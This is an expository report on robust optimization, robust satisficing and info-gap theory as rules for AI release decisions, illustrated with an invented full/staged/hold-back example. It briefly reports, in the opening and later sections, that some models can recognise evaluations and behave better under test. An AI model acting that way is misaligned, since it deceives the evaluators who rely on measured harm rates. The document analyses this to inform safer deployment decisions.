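# Robust satisficing and robust optimization as rules for deciding whether to deploy AI systems

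## What makes an AI deployment decision hard, and which two rules are on offer?

Robust optimization and robust satisficing are two rules for choosing among options when a decision maker has an estimate of the consequences but no trustworthy probabilities for how wrong the estimate is. Someone who follows robust optimization sets a range of possible error and picks the option whose worst outcome within that range is best. Someone who follows robust satisficing sets an acceptable outcome and picks the option that achieves it under the widest range of error. Companies that build AI systems, and the governments that regulate them, face this kind of decision whenever a new model is ready.

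Suppose a company has trained a model and must decide whether to release it, to whom, and with which restrictions. It first tests the model and counts how often the model does something harmful. That count is the company's best guide, though an imperfect one, to what will happen once millions of people use the model for purposes no tester thought of. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) synthesises the evidence on general-purpose AI and draws on more than 100 experts. *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary by the civil-society digital policy project CADE (2026), says that tests before deployment do not always predict behaviour in the real world. The press release, carried by the news agency AAP (2026) as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, says that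 some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. If a model behaves better under test than in use, its measured harm rate is too low, and more testing of the same kind may not show by how much.

### The parts of the decision, and an invented example

Decision theorists break a problem like this into acts, states and outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of someone planning a long walk. The acts are taking an umbrella and leaving it at home. The states are rain and no rain, which the walker can't control. Each pairing of an act with a state has an outcome, such as staying dry but carrying an umbrella.

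In describing the two robust rules, this report uses "estimate" to mean the decision maker's best single guess at an uncertain quantity, and "requirement" to mean the least result the decision maker will accept. The requirement is usually called the outcome threshold here, and its symbol is Rc. It differs from what AI developers usually mean by a threshold, which is a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which a safety framework requires further safeguards.

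The following release decision is invented and uses round numbers. A developer has measured how often its model causes harm in tests. The true rate after release is u times the measured rate. The tests may have missed harms but, by assumption, have not overcounted them, so u is at least 1. The developer's best estimate of u, written u0, is 1, which means the measured rate is correct. The developer has three options.

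- Full release (A) yields 100 - 20u.
- Staged release with safeguards (B) yields 70 - 5u.
- Holding back (C) yields 10, whatever u is.

The first formula represents 100 points of benefit minus 20 points for each multiple of the measured harm rate. Option B brings less benefit because it reaches fewer people, but its safeguards and smaller audience keep the deduction for harm to 5 points per multiple. Putting benefit and harm on one scale is a large step, since someone has to decide how much benefit outweighs a given harm. The example assumes that decision has already been made, so only u is uncertain.

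| Option | u = 1 (the estimate) | u = 2 | u = 3 | u = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full release | 80 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| B: staged release with safeguards | 65 | 60 | 55 | 45 |
| C: holding back | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

At the estimate, full release beats staged release by 15 points. But each further unit of u lowers the value of full release by 20 points and of staged release by only 5, so the lead is gone at u = 2, and beyond u = 4.5 holding the model back would be better than full release. The first column shows how good each option is if the estimate is right, but not how fast it gets worse if the estimate is wrong. Uncertainty about u doesn't always matter. If full release yielded 100 - 5u, it would beat staged release at every value of u, and the developer could choose between those two without settling how large u is. The decision is hard when the option that looks best at the estimate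 also depends most heavily on the estimate being right.

Something similar happens with real data. In *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010) built investment portfolios from ten assets, using 300 months of past returns. Some portfolios were exact solutions for those returns, trading off expected gain against the chance of losing money. Others came from robust methods, which guard against a set of possible returns. The exact portfolios did best on the original data, though often only slightly. The researchers then changed every return at random by up to 1 percent, and the exact portfolios' chance of loss rose by as much as 5 to 6 percentage points. With changes of up to 2 percent, at least one robust portfolio always did better. This was a single random trial, although the researchers call its results typical.

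### Risk and deep uncertainty

If the developer knew how likely each value of u was, the release would be a gamble with known odds. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical study of robust satisficing, recounts the best-known way of distinguishing that case, which comes from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. People decide under risk when they know the probability of each outcome, and under uncertainty when the probabilities are unknown or not even meaningful. The economist Frank Knight had drawn much the same distinction in 1921. Daniel Ellsberg later illustrated it with two urns, as described in *What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010). One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People who have to draw a red ball typically prefer the first urn.

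Deep uncertainty is a newer term, from operations research and policy analysis. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research organisation RAND, applies it to cases where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of a system, the probabilities of its key variables, or the value of the possible results. The choice between A, B and C is hard because the probabilities are missing, so deep uncertainty here means that one can list the possible futures, at least in part, but cannot defend any probabilities for them.

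The words "at least in part" are needed because an actual release differs from the example. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a survey of research on the idea, distinguish ambiguity, where all the possible states are known but their probabilities are not, from uncertainty, where nobody can list all the states. The invented example involves only ambiguity, because the only unknown is u, which is some number from 1 upwards. In an actual release, a model may do a kind of harm that no test measured. No value of u can represent that harm, because it is not a multiple of the measured rate.

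Developers can estimate probabilities more reliably for some AI releases than for others. Schwartz and colleagues point out that past frequencies support a probability only once someone has decided which past events are relevant. They give the example of a baseball statistician, who has to change the forecast for a team if the team changes. When a developer makes a small update to a chatbot with years of incident logs, the logs are probably still relevant, as a team's record is when the team stays the same. If a model has abilities that none of its predecessors had, the developer has few relevant past events to count.

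AI researchers have argued over the same issue for AI catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on numerical forecasts of such catastrophes. Molly Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating beliefs as probabilities lets others track who forecasts AI progress accurately, and that these numbers complement scenario planning. Her case is strongest when outcomes are known often enough to score the forecasts. Forecasts of a released model's harm rate could be scored this way, but the developer has to decide whether to release the model before the score is known.

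### Expected utility, and why people dispute it here

The standard rule for decisions under risk is to maximize expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of an option is the average utility of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability given that option:

EU(option) = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome × utility of the outcome)

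In one version of the umbrella example, rain has probability 0.6. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whether or not it rains, while leaving it is worth 0 in rain and 10 otherwise. Taking it is therefore better, with an expected value of 5 against 4. If the probability of rain were 0.4, leaving it would be better, with an expected value of 6 against 5. The rule needs the probability of rain, and a different probability can change the answer.

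This happens in the release example. Assume that the points are utilities and, for simplicity, that u is either 1 or 5. If the developer gives u = 5 a probability of 20 percent, full release has an expected value of 64 and staged release has 61. At 30 percent, the values are 56 and 59, so the recommendation switches from full to staged release. A developer with little data on comparable releases would struggle to justify choosing 20 percent over 30.

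A defender of expected utility can fairly reply that near the point where the recommendation flips, the two options are almost equally good in expectation, so a small mistake in the probability loses only a few points. A large mistake is a more serious worry. If the developer says 20 percent when the evidence equally allows 80, it picks full release, which at 80 percent is worth 16 against 49 for staged release. Mogensen and Thorstad trace much of the interest in robustness to the worry that a policy that is best on someone's favourite probabilities may be poor, or even catastrophic in expectation, on others that the evidence does not exclude. Schwartz and colleagues go further and say that maximizing utility under radical uncertainty may be self-deceptive, since it means assigning probabilities where none can be specified. Robert Lempert of RAND argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty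 and the Great Acceleration* (2025) that policy advice based on predictions can undermine public trust under these conditions.

Giving every state the same probability when nothing favours one over another makes the result depend on how one divides up the states. Gustafsson (2023), in *Decisions under Ignorance*, compares an option worth 8 in a first state and 2 in a second with an option worth 1 and 7. With equal probabilities, the first option has the higher expected value, 5 against 4. But if one describes the second state as two duplicate states and gives all three a probability of one third, the second option has the higher expected value, again 5 against 4, though nothing about the situation has changed. A developer who divided the possible values of u into "about right", "somewhat too low" and "far too low" would have the same problem, because dividing the last category more finely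 would give it more weight.

Some philosophers would still use expected utility. John Broome, writing about climate change, concedes that the evidence does not settle the probabilities, but he advises policymakers to stay with expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values" (quoted in Mogensen and Thorstad). He thinks the theory is well founded enough to use even with bad inputs. Its defenders offer two main kinds of argument. The first relies on representation theorems, which show that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility, for some set of probabilities and utilities. The second is that maximizing expected utility gives good results over many decisions. Neither quite resolves the developer's difficulty. The theorems guarantee that a consistent chooser has some probabilities, but not that those probabilities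 match the world, and good long-run results are hard to count on if one bad release can do damage that later good ones do not repair. Still, anyone who rejects Broome's position needs to offer another rule.

### Where the two rules come from

Robust optimization descends from a rule of the statistician Abraham Wald. In a 1939 paper, according to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, he treated estimation and hypothesis testing as special cases of a general decision problem and defined rules that minimize the largest possible risk. Stated for gains instead of losses, this is maximin, which ranks options by their worst possible outcomes. A. L. Soyster published the first study in robust optimization proper in 1973, according to *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015). The field grew rapidly from the late 1990s, when Aharon Ben-Tal, Arkadi Nemirovski, Laurent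 El Ghaoui and others found forms of the problem that computers could solve quickly.

Satisficing goes back to a 1955 article by the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. As Artinger and colleagues describe it, Simon's decision maker sets an aspiration level, searches through the options, and accepts one that meets it, perhaps lowering the level if nothing does. Robust satisficing keeps the aspiration level, now called the outcome threshold, but among the options that meet it, the decision maker prefers the one that would still meet it under the most error. Simon wanted a rule that people with limited knowledge and computing power could follow, while Schwartz and colleagues defend robust satisficing by pointing to gaps in the available information, which would remain however well people could calculate.

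The best-known version of the rule is info-gap theory, developed by Yakov Ben-Haim at the Technion in Israel. It began with the problem of using a detector to measure a small amount of a toxic or radioactive element scattered through another material (Technion, *Assay of Material*). The signal depends on where the element sits, because the surrounding material absorbs radiation, and nobody has the data to say which arrangements are likely. Ben-Haim's work on this problem in 1985 produced an early model of uncertainty without probabilities. He went on to study mechanical systems and their reliability, and then developed a general theory of decisions in *Information Gap Decision Theory* (Ben-Haim, 2001). An info-gap is the disparity between what one knows and what one needs to know to decide responsibly (Technion slides, 2022).

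To use robust optimization, the developer with options A, B and C must say how large u might be. Robust satisficing doesn't require this, but the developer must instead specify the worst result it will accept.

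## How does robust optimization choose?

Robust optimization applies Wald's maximin, the rule of picking the option with the best worst outcome, to an uncertainty set. The set contains every value of the uncertain quantity that the analysis considers, which in the release example means every value that the developer allows for u. As a formula, the rule is:

max over options of [ min over u in the uncertainty set of value(option, u) ]

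Sniedovich (2011), in *A classical decision theoretic perspective on worst-case analysis*, explains the formula as a game. Wald adapted it from John von Neumann's game theory by making Nature the second player. The decision maker moves first, and Nature responds with the state that is worst for the chosen option. Assuming that Nature always picks the worst state makes its response predictable, so the decision maker can calculate with one known state for each option instead of many possible ones. This doesn't require believing that the world is hostile.

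The order of moves can matter. Suppose a developer has time to protect a model against only one of two attacks. If Nature moves second, it picks the attack the developer left open, whereas if Nature had to move first, the developer could see the attack and block it. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) also has the decision maker move first, and shows that the worst-case value of a decision never rises as the adversary's range of moves grows. This is because the adversary keeps all its old moves and gains new ones.

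### The rule applied to the release example

Suppose the developer believes that u lies between 1 and 1 + h, where h is the horizon of uncertainty, or how far the truth may lie from the estimate. Full release and staged release both lose value as u grows, so the worst state for each is u = 1 + h. Substituting that into the formulas gives their worst-case values.

| Option | Worst case | h = 0.5 | h = 3 | h = 12 |
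|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: full release | 80 - 20h | 70 | 20 | -160 |
| B: staged release with safeguards | 65 - 5h | 62.5 | 50 | 5 |
| C: holding back | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Full release has the best worst case when h is below 1, staged release when h is between 1 and 11, and holding back when h is above 11.

This protection means a lower score if the estimate is right, a loss researchers call the price of robustness. At h = 3, the developer picks staged release and gets 65 points if the estimate is right, 15 fewer than with full release, but its worst case is 50 instead of 20. The tradeoff is much worse at h = 12, where the developer holds back instead of choosing staged release and gives up 55 points at the estimate to improve the worst case by 5.

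Sniedovich also gives a second form of the rule, which leads to the same choice:

choose an option and a number v to make v as large as possible, subject to v ≤ value(option, u) for every u in the uncertainty set

The option's value must never fall below v. At h = 3, staged release has to satisfy v ≤ 70 - 5u for every u from 1 to 4. Of these infinitely many constraints, the one at u = 4 is the tightest, and it limits v to 50. The limit is 20 for full release and 10 for holding back, so the largest possible v is 50. Much of the technical work in robust optimization is replacing an infinite list of constraints with a short one that a computer can handle. Here one constraint per option is enough, because each option's value is linear in u.

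### Choosing the shape of the uncertainty set

With one unknown, the set is an interval. A real release has several unknowns, and the developer must also decide which errors could happen together. Suppose the 20 points that full release is estimated to lose come from four kinds of harm, 5 points from each. Testing may have missed up to 30 further points of the first kind, 15 of the second, 10 of the third and 5 of the fourth. Every figure is a quarter as large for staged release.

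A box set lets each kind of harm take any value in its own range, regardless of the values of the others. In the worst case all four are at their maximum, which lowers full release by another 60 points, to 20. *Robust limit analysis theory for computing worst-case limit loads under uncertainties* (2022), an engineering study, calls the box the most conservative of the usual shapes.

An ellipsoid cuts off the corners of the box, where everything goes wrong at once. If x1 to x4 are the extra points of harm under full release, one such set is:

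(x1/30)² + (x2/15)² + (x3/10)² + (x4/5)² ≤ 1

The first harm can still reach 30, but only if the other three stay at zero. The largest total is about 35.4 points, the square root of 30² + 15² + 10² + 5².

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim proposed another way to exclude the corners, the budget of uncertainty. In that set, each kind of harm i has the form:

harm i = estimate i + d_i × δ_i, with each δ_i between 0 and 1, and δ_1 + ... + δ_n ≤ Γ

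Here d_i is the largest possible error in harm i, and Γ (gamma) is the budget. *Constructing Data-Driven Budgeted Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (Fairbrother, Goerigk and Zeng, 2026) describes Γ as an adversary's budget for attacks. If Γ = 0, the adversary can't change anything, so every estimate is right. If Γ = n, it can push all n quantities to their limits, so the set is the full box. For values in between, it raises the harms with the largest possible errors first. If Γ = 1, it adds 30 points of the first harm, which leaves full release at 50. If Γ = 2, it adds 30 + 15 = 45 points, which leaves 35.

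| Uncertainty set | Worst case, full release | Worst case, staged release |
|---|---|---|
| Budget Γ = 0 (estimate only) | 80 | 65 |
| Budget Γ = 0.5 | 65 | 61.25 |
| Budget Γ = 1 | 50 | 57.5 |
| Ellipsoid | 44.6 | 56.2 |
| Budget Γ = 2 | 35 | 53.75 |
| Budget Γ = 4 (box) | 20 | 50 |

The recommendation changes from full to staged release at Γ = 2/3, so a developer who expects at least one of the four estimates to be as wrong as possible should choose staged release.

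A small budget makes sense if the errors have separate causes, because they are then unlikely to all reach their limits together. It makes less sense if the errors share a cause, such as a model recognising tests and behaving better in them. All four measured rates could then be too low at once, and the developer would need an uncertainty set close to the box.

In other cases, knowing how quantities are linked makes the set smaller. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Na and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a planner ships goods to two stores, each of which may need anything from 0 to 1 unit. If the planner treats the two demands as unrelated, the worst-case cost is 600. If the second store always needs between 0.5 and 0.75 units more than the first, the worst-case cost falls to 450. A cap of 1.5 units on total demand also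 lowers it to 450, but only if the planner can decide the final shipments after seeing the demand. If all shipments must be fixed in advance, the cap doesn't lower the cost, because either store might still need a full unit. A developer that starts with a staged release is in a similar position if it can widen or withdraw access once incident reports come in. The formula 70 - 5u in the invented example leaves out the value of that later choice, so it may make staged release look worse than it is.

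Budgeted sets are popular partly because they are easy to compute with. Fairbrother and colleagues point out that if a computer can solve a selection problem efficiently when the costs are certain, it can also do so with a budgeted set, whereas a plain list of possible scenarios makes all but trivial problems of this kind intractable in general. But they say that after more than 20 years of research, it is still largely unknown how to build such a set from data in a principled way. They propose a method that limits the damage from a badly fitting set. In their illustration, the worst-case cost of a decision based on the constructed set, measured over the cases in the data, is at most 1.56 times the lowest achievable. That guarantee covers only the cases in the data, and a new AI model may cause harms outside them.

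### Sets of probability distributions

The rule so far uses no probabilities, so it may ignore useful information. In another invented example, suppose the developer has records of ten earlier releases. In eight of them the true harm rate matched the measured rate, and in two it was three times as high. If those frequencies applied to the new model, u would average 1.4, and full release would be worth 72 points on average, against 63 for staged release. But the new model may differ from the earlier ones, so the frequencies may not apply.

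Distributionally robust optimization is designed for this situation. The decision maker chooses a set of probability distributions and picks the option with the best expected value under the worst distribution in the set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock to order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so a set defined this way also contains implausible ones. Many researchers now instead use all the distributions within a certain distance of the one in the data.

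A common choice is the Wasserstein distance. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) compares each distribution to a pile of dirt. In the simplest version, the distance between two piles is the least work it takes to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of dirt times how far it moves. Moving 30 percent of the probability from u = 1 to u = 3 takes 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 units of work, as does moving 6 percent from u = 1 to u = 11.

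The developer then chooses a radius ε, the largest error in the recorded distribution that it wants to guard against. An error of size ε can raise the average of u by at most ε, so the worst-case expected value is 72 - 20ε for full release and 63 - 5ε for staged release. Full release has the higher worst-case value only if ε is below 0.6. It loses that advantage if the developer wants to guard against a 50 percent chance that u is 3, rather than the recorded 20 percent.

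More data can justify a smaller radius, but the radius shrinks slowly when many quantities are uncertain. The 2019 tutorial cites a result that, with N observations of m uncertain quantities, the distance between the data and the truth cannot in general shrink faster than N^(-1/m). With four kinds of harm, halving the distance would take about 16 times as many observations, and few developers have even ten comparable releases. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim, 2022) quotes a theorem under which the chance that the truth lies outside the radius falls exponentially as the radius grows. The theorem assumes that the data are independent samples from the distribution that will apply later, and that extreme values are very rare. Both assumptions are doubtful for a model with new abilities.

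### Is the rule too cautious?

People have long criticised worst-case rules as too pessimistic. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann object that robust optimization treats all values in the set equally and ranks options only by the worst one. This can lead to odd choices. If the release example had a fourth option worth 51 points whatever u is, maximin at h = 3 would rank it above staged release, whose worst case is 50, even though staged release would do better at every u below 3.8.

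Defenders reply that the decision maker controls how cautious the rule is by choosing the size of the set. Under the same rule, the choice is to hold back at h = 12 and to release fully at h = 0.5. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, make this reply more precise by showing that, for small sets, minimizing the worst-case expected cost is nearly the same as minimizing the ordinary expected cost plus a penalty. The penalty depends on the size of the set and on how quickly the expected cost rises as the probabilities become less accurate.

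The release example has the same structure, since each worst case is the value at the estimate minus h times the points lost per unit of u. Moving from full to staged release lowers the value at the estimate by 15 points and the loss per unit by 15, so it improves the worst case if h is above 1. Moving from staged release to holding back lowers the value at the estimate by 55 points and the loss per unit by 5, so it improves the worst case only if h is above 11. Gotoh and colleagues suggest redesigning the system when robustness requires giving up too much value. In their inventory problem, contracts that let a buyer return goods made the result less sensitive to errors in the demand forecast. Better safeguards could likewise make the result of an AI release less sensitive to errors in the estimate.

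So robust optimization need not be cautious. How cautious it is depends on the choice of h. One approach is to make the set large enough to contain the truth with a stated probability. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, proves that the result will then be at least as good as the worst case in the set, with at least that probability. If the developer could show that u is at most 4 with a probability of 95 percent, staged release would be worth at least 50 points with at least that probability. A larger set makes the guarantee more likely to hold but lowers the guaranteed value. The guarantee limits how often the result falls below 50, but not how far. If u turned out to be 8, staged release would be worth 30 and full release -60.

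Under deep uncertainty, though, nobody can defend the 95 percent. Gotoh and colleagues add that a conventional confidence level has no particular connection with good results, since people choose it without regard to the data or the objective. The developer could instead test different sizes on held-out data, but that again needs relevant past cases. However, the developer rarely needs an exact figure. Any h between 1 and 11 leads to staged release, so the developer only has to defend the claim that the true harm rate could be more than twice the measured rate, but not more than 12 times.

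### Chance and human adversaries

Planning for the worst case is more reasonable when an opponent is trying to bring it about. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) examines how to divide a limited budget among sites that need protection. The best policy against chance threats is to spend where the money reduces expected damage most, whereas against an intelligent adversary it is to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

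An invented example shows how defending against an attacker differs from defending against chance. An attack would do 100 points of damage at site X or 60 at site Y, and the defender has 10 units of effort. Each unit reduces the damage by 2 points at X or by 5 at Y. If the two sites are equally likely to be hit, the defender should spend everything on Y, which gives an expected damage of 55, compared with 70 for spending everything on X. But an attacker who sees this will strike X and do 100 points of damage. Against that attacker, the defender should spend everything on X, which limits the damage to 80.

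Wald gave Nature the second move as a device, since rain does not become more likely because someone left an umbrella at home. But an attacker may choose a target because the defender left it unprotected. A real person then makes the second move, and the worst case is a forecast of what that person will do.

Golany and colleagues wrote about physical sites, but a released AI model faces both kinds of threat. People who want help with a cyberattack look for the model's weakest point, and they can keep trying and share what works. Bad medical advice given by accident involves no such search. A developer could therefore reasonably plan for the worst case with deliberate misuse and rely more on averages with accidents, where it has usable records. The release example does not show this difference because it uses a single number, u.

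The choice of method also depends on whether the data go wrong before or after the decision. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, recommend worst-case methods for changes that come after the decision, including manipulation by malicious actors during deployment. If the data were corrupted before the decision, the analyst can try to correct them, which justifies a more optimistic method. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test distorts the data before release, so by this reasoning the developer should first try to correct the measured harm rate. The developer can do this only with some way of learning how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

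Even a real attacker is weaker than Wald's Nature. Attackers have limited time and skill, do not know every safeguard, and may want money more than maximum damage. A developer that assumes they will find and exploit every weakness at once will be too cautious. The budget Γ is useful here because it can represent the number of weaknesses a capable attacker could exploit together, which the developer can investigate.

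## How does robust satisficing choose?

A developer who uses robust satisficing starts from the outcome threshold and works out, for each option, how wrong the estimate could be before the result falls below it.

Info-gap theory turns this into a calculation. *Info-Gap Economics* (Ben-Haim, 2008) lists its three ingredients: a model of the system, a model of the uncertainty and a performance requirement. The model of the system is a function R(q, u), which gives the result of choosing option q when the uncertain quantity is u. In the release example, q is A, B or C, and R(A, u) is 100 - 20u. The performance requirement is the outcome threshold, Rc.

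The model of the uncertainty is less familiar. It is a whole family of uncertainty sets, written U(h), with one set for each horizon of uncertainty h. In the release example:

U(h) = all values of u from 1 to 1 + h, for every h ≥ 0

*Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps* (Ben-Haim, 2016) gives two properties that every such family has. At h = 0 the set contains only the estimate, and each set contains all the sets with a smaller h. The family has no largest set, because the developer does not claim to know how wrong the estimate could be. Some quantities have natural limits. If u were the probability that a conversation ends in harm, it couldn't exceed 1. Ben-Haim points out that this kind of limit comes from the definition of probability, not from knowledge of the situation.

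### Robustness in the release example

The robustness of an option is the largest horizon of uncertainty at which it still meets the outcome threshold:

robustness(q, Rc) = the largest h for which R(q, u) ≥ Rc for every u in U(h)

Setting an option's worst result within U(h) equal to Rc and solving for h gives its robustness. The worst result of full release is 80 - 20h, so its robustness is (80 - Rc)/20. The worst result of staged release is 65 - 5h, so its robustness is (65 - Rc)/5. Holding back yields 10 whatever u is. If Rc is 10 or less, it never fails, so its robustness is unlimited. If Rc is higher, it fails even when the estimate is right. In *Decision trade-offs under severe info-gap uncertainty*, Ben-Haim (2001) sets the robustness at zero when an option can't meet the requirement at any horizon.

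| Option | Rc = 70 | Rc = 40 | Rc = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: full release | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| B: staged release with safeguards | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| C: holding back | 0 | 0 | unlimited |

A developer that needs at least 70 points should choose full release, but it has little room for error, because the result falls below 70 if the true harm rate is more than 1.5 times the measured rate. A developer that needs only 40 points should choose staged release, which still yields 40 when the true rate is six times the measured rate. Full release yields at least 40 only if the true rate is no more than three times the measured rate.

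In the last column, oddly, a developer that will accept anything from 0 upwards should hold back, because holding back can't fall below 0 and staged release does once u passes 14. Yet staged release is worth 65 points at the estimate, against 10 for holding back, and it does better at every u below 12. All results at or above the threshold count the same under the rule, so a very low threshold leads to the most cautious choice. A developer that finds this absurd probably has a higher threshold than it stated. If it requires even slightly more than 10 points, holding back is no longer acceptable. Ben-Haim expects this kind of revision and says decision makers often go back and forth between the threshold and the option before settling on both.

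Staged release has a robustness of 5, which means it would still be acceptable if the true harm rate were up to six times the measured rate. This does not show that the true rate will stay within that limit. Ben-Haim says explicitly that robustness measures how large an error would still leave a decision acceptable, not how large the error actually is, so someone still has to judge whether a sixfold error is a lot. Critics object that a search outward from an untrustworthy estimate covers only the possibilities around that estimate. Some other methods instead measure robustness as the share of imagined futures in which an option does acceptably.

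### Robustness curves and where they cross

Plotting robustness against the outcome threshold gives a curve for each option. For full and staged release, the curves are straight lines that slope down, because the developer can tolerate less error when it demands a better outcome. Ben-Haim interprets the slope as the cost of robustness. To tolerate one more unit of h, the developer must lower its threshold by 20 points under full release but only 5 under staged release.

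The line for full release reaches zero at Rc = 80, the result predicted if the estimate is correct. Ben-Haim calls this property zeroing. He concludes that predicted outcomes are a poor basis for choosing a design when the models behind them may be badly wrong, because those predictions have no robustness to model error.

Zeroing is true almost by definition. If any adverse error lowers the result, a developer that demands the full predicted result has left no room for error. Zeroing doesn't apply to holding back, whose predicted 10 points are safe at any horizon because they don't depend on u. It also gives no reason to prefer staged release to full release. At a threshold of 65, the predicted result of staged release, staged release has no robustness, while full release has a robustness of 0.75. The reason to prefer staged release is that its robustness rises four times as fast as full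 release's when the threshold is lowered.

The two lines cross at Rc = 60, where both options have a robustness of 1. Full release is more robust for thresholds between 60 and 80, and staged release for thresholds between 10 and 60. Above 80, every option has zero robustness, so the rule can't choose among them. Ben-Haim calls the switch at the crossing point a preference reversal. In *Info-Gap Economics* he proves that, in models where the best and worst results change linearly with h, two curves cross at a positive robustness exactly when the option with the better prediction is also more sensitive to error, as full release is here. If full release yielded 100 - 5u instead, its line would run parallel to that of staged release and never cross it.

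### The innovation dilemma

Ben-Haim uses crossing curves to analyse what he calls the innovation dilemma, a choice between a promising but unfamiliar option and a familiar one that looks less good. *Info-Gap Theory* (Ben-Haim, 2025) explains that the innovation may turn out much worse than the standard approach because people know less about it. New drugs, energy sources and teaching methods all raise this dilemma, according to *Managing innovation dilemmas* (Ben-Haim, 2019). People have to decide now, before they learn more about the innovation.

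Ben-Haim (2012), in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, approaches the dilemma through two easy cases. A plainly unacceptable situation has to change, while nothing justifies changing one that is fine. He infers that the right choice depends on what the decision maker needs, and that no general maxim such as "always try to improve" can replace a judgement about those needs. Between the easy cases, the decision maker should pick the option that more robustly achieves the result it needs.

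His worked example is a metal plate with a drilled hole. Stress concentrates at the edge of the hole, and an irregular shape can make this worse. The designer can leave the hole as drilled or polish it. The best estimate for the unpolished hole is a perfect circle, with a peak stress 2.0 times the stress applied to the plate, but drilling can leave fine blemishes that are hard to predict. Polishing removes the blemishes but leaves the hole slightly out of round, which raises the predicted peak to 2.9 times the applied stress. The robustness curves for the two options cross at a peak of about 3.3 times the applied stress. If the plate can't tolerate a peak above 3.1, the designer should leave the hole unpolished. If it can tolerate 3.5, polishing is more robust. The same dilemma arises whenever the option with the better prediction is also more exposed to error, even if that option isn't new.

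In this example, as in the release example, the stricter requirement favours the more uncertain option. This is a concern for AI releases because competitors may influence how strict the requirement is. Ben-Haim observes that a firm in a competitive market only needs a product better than its rivals', and he counts beating them as a form of satisficing. If a rival's launch leads the developer to raise its threshold from 40 to 70, robust satisficing switches from recommending staged release to recommending full release, although nobody has learned anything new about the model's safety. Full release has a robustness of only 0.5 at the new threshold, whereas staged release had a robustness of 5 at the old one, so the developer has far less room for error. A developer that already favours full release could get the same recommendation by choosing a suitable threshold after seeing the curves.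 It therefore matters who sets Rc, and whether they set it before the test results come in.

### Several unknowns and several requirements

In many info-gap problems the robustness has the same form as in the release example:

robustness = (predicted result - Rc) / (loss per unit of h)

The numerator is the safety margin at the estimate, and the denominator is the sensitivity to error. Ben-Haim derives a formula like this for an investment portfolio whose assets all have uncertain future values. The margin is the portfolio's predicted value minus the least acceptable value, and the sensitivity depends on how much money is in the assets whose values are hardest to predict.

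The unknown can be an entire curve. In *Vibration Suppression with Uncertain Load*, Ben-Haim (2025) considers a beam clamped at one end, a simple model of a crane, a radio tower or an airplane wing. The force on the beam varies over time in a way the designer can't predict. U(h) contains every history of the force whose squared difference from the expected history, added up over time, is at most h². The beam must not bend beyond a critical angle, so its robustness is the gap between that angle and the predicted one, divided by the beam's sensitivity to the force. Ben-Haim compares six designs that differ in stiffness and in damping, which is how quickly the beam loses the energy of its vibration. Stiff designs are more robust while the expected force lasts, but heavily damped designs are more robust after it ends. The designer therefore has to specify when the limit on bending applies, as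 well as what it is.

Measuring the error in many quantities with a single h takes some judgement. In another invented example, a developer has an outcome threshold of 35 and can afford only one of two safeguards. With either one, the release is worth 65 points at the estimate. The misuse safeguard prevents three quarters of any deliberate harm that the tests missed, and the accident safeguard does the same for accidental harm.

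Suppose the developer thinks the tests could have missed twice as much misuse as accidental harm. It might then assume that, before either safeguard is applied, missed misuse could lower the result by up to 20h points and missed accidents by up to 10h. With the misuse safeguard, the worst result is 65 - 5h - 10h, which gives a robustness of 2. With the accident safeguard, it is 65 - 20h - 2.5h, which gives a robustness of about 1.3. If the developer instead thinks the tests could have missed twice as much accidental harm as misuse, the accident safeguard is more robust. To use info-gap theory, the developer must specify how large the errors are relative to each other, though not how large they actually are. In the drilled-hole example, Ben-Haim treats the relative sizes of the possible shape errors as known.

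A developer can also set several requirements. An option's overall robustness is then its lowest robustness for any one of them. Ben-Haim uses this for economic policies that must keep a quantity between an upper and a lower limit. He warns that the two requirements tend to conflict, since moving the quantity away from one limit brings it closer to the other. A developer would face a similar conflict if it required a safeguard to block most harmful requests and very few legitimate ones.

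Separate requirements also reduce the need to put benefit and harm on one scale. Suppose the developer wants at least 40 points overall and no more than 50 points of harm. A large benefit then cannot make up for harm above 50 points. Full release causes 20u points of harm and stays within the harm limit only up to u = 2.5, so its robustness falls from 2 to 1.5. Staged release causes 5u points and stays within the limit up to u = 10, so its robustness remains 5.

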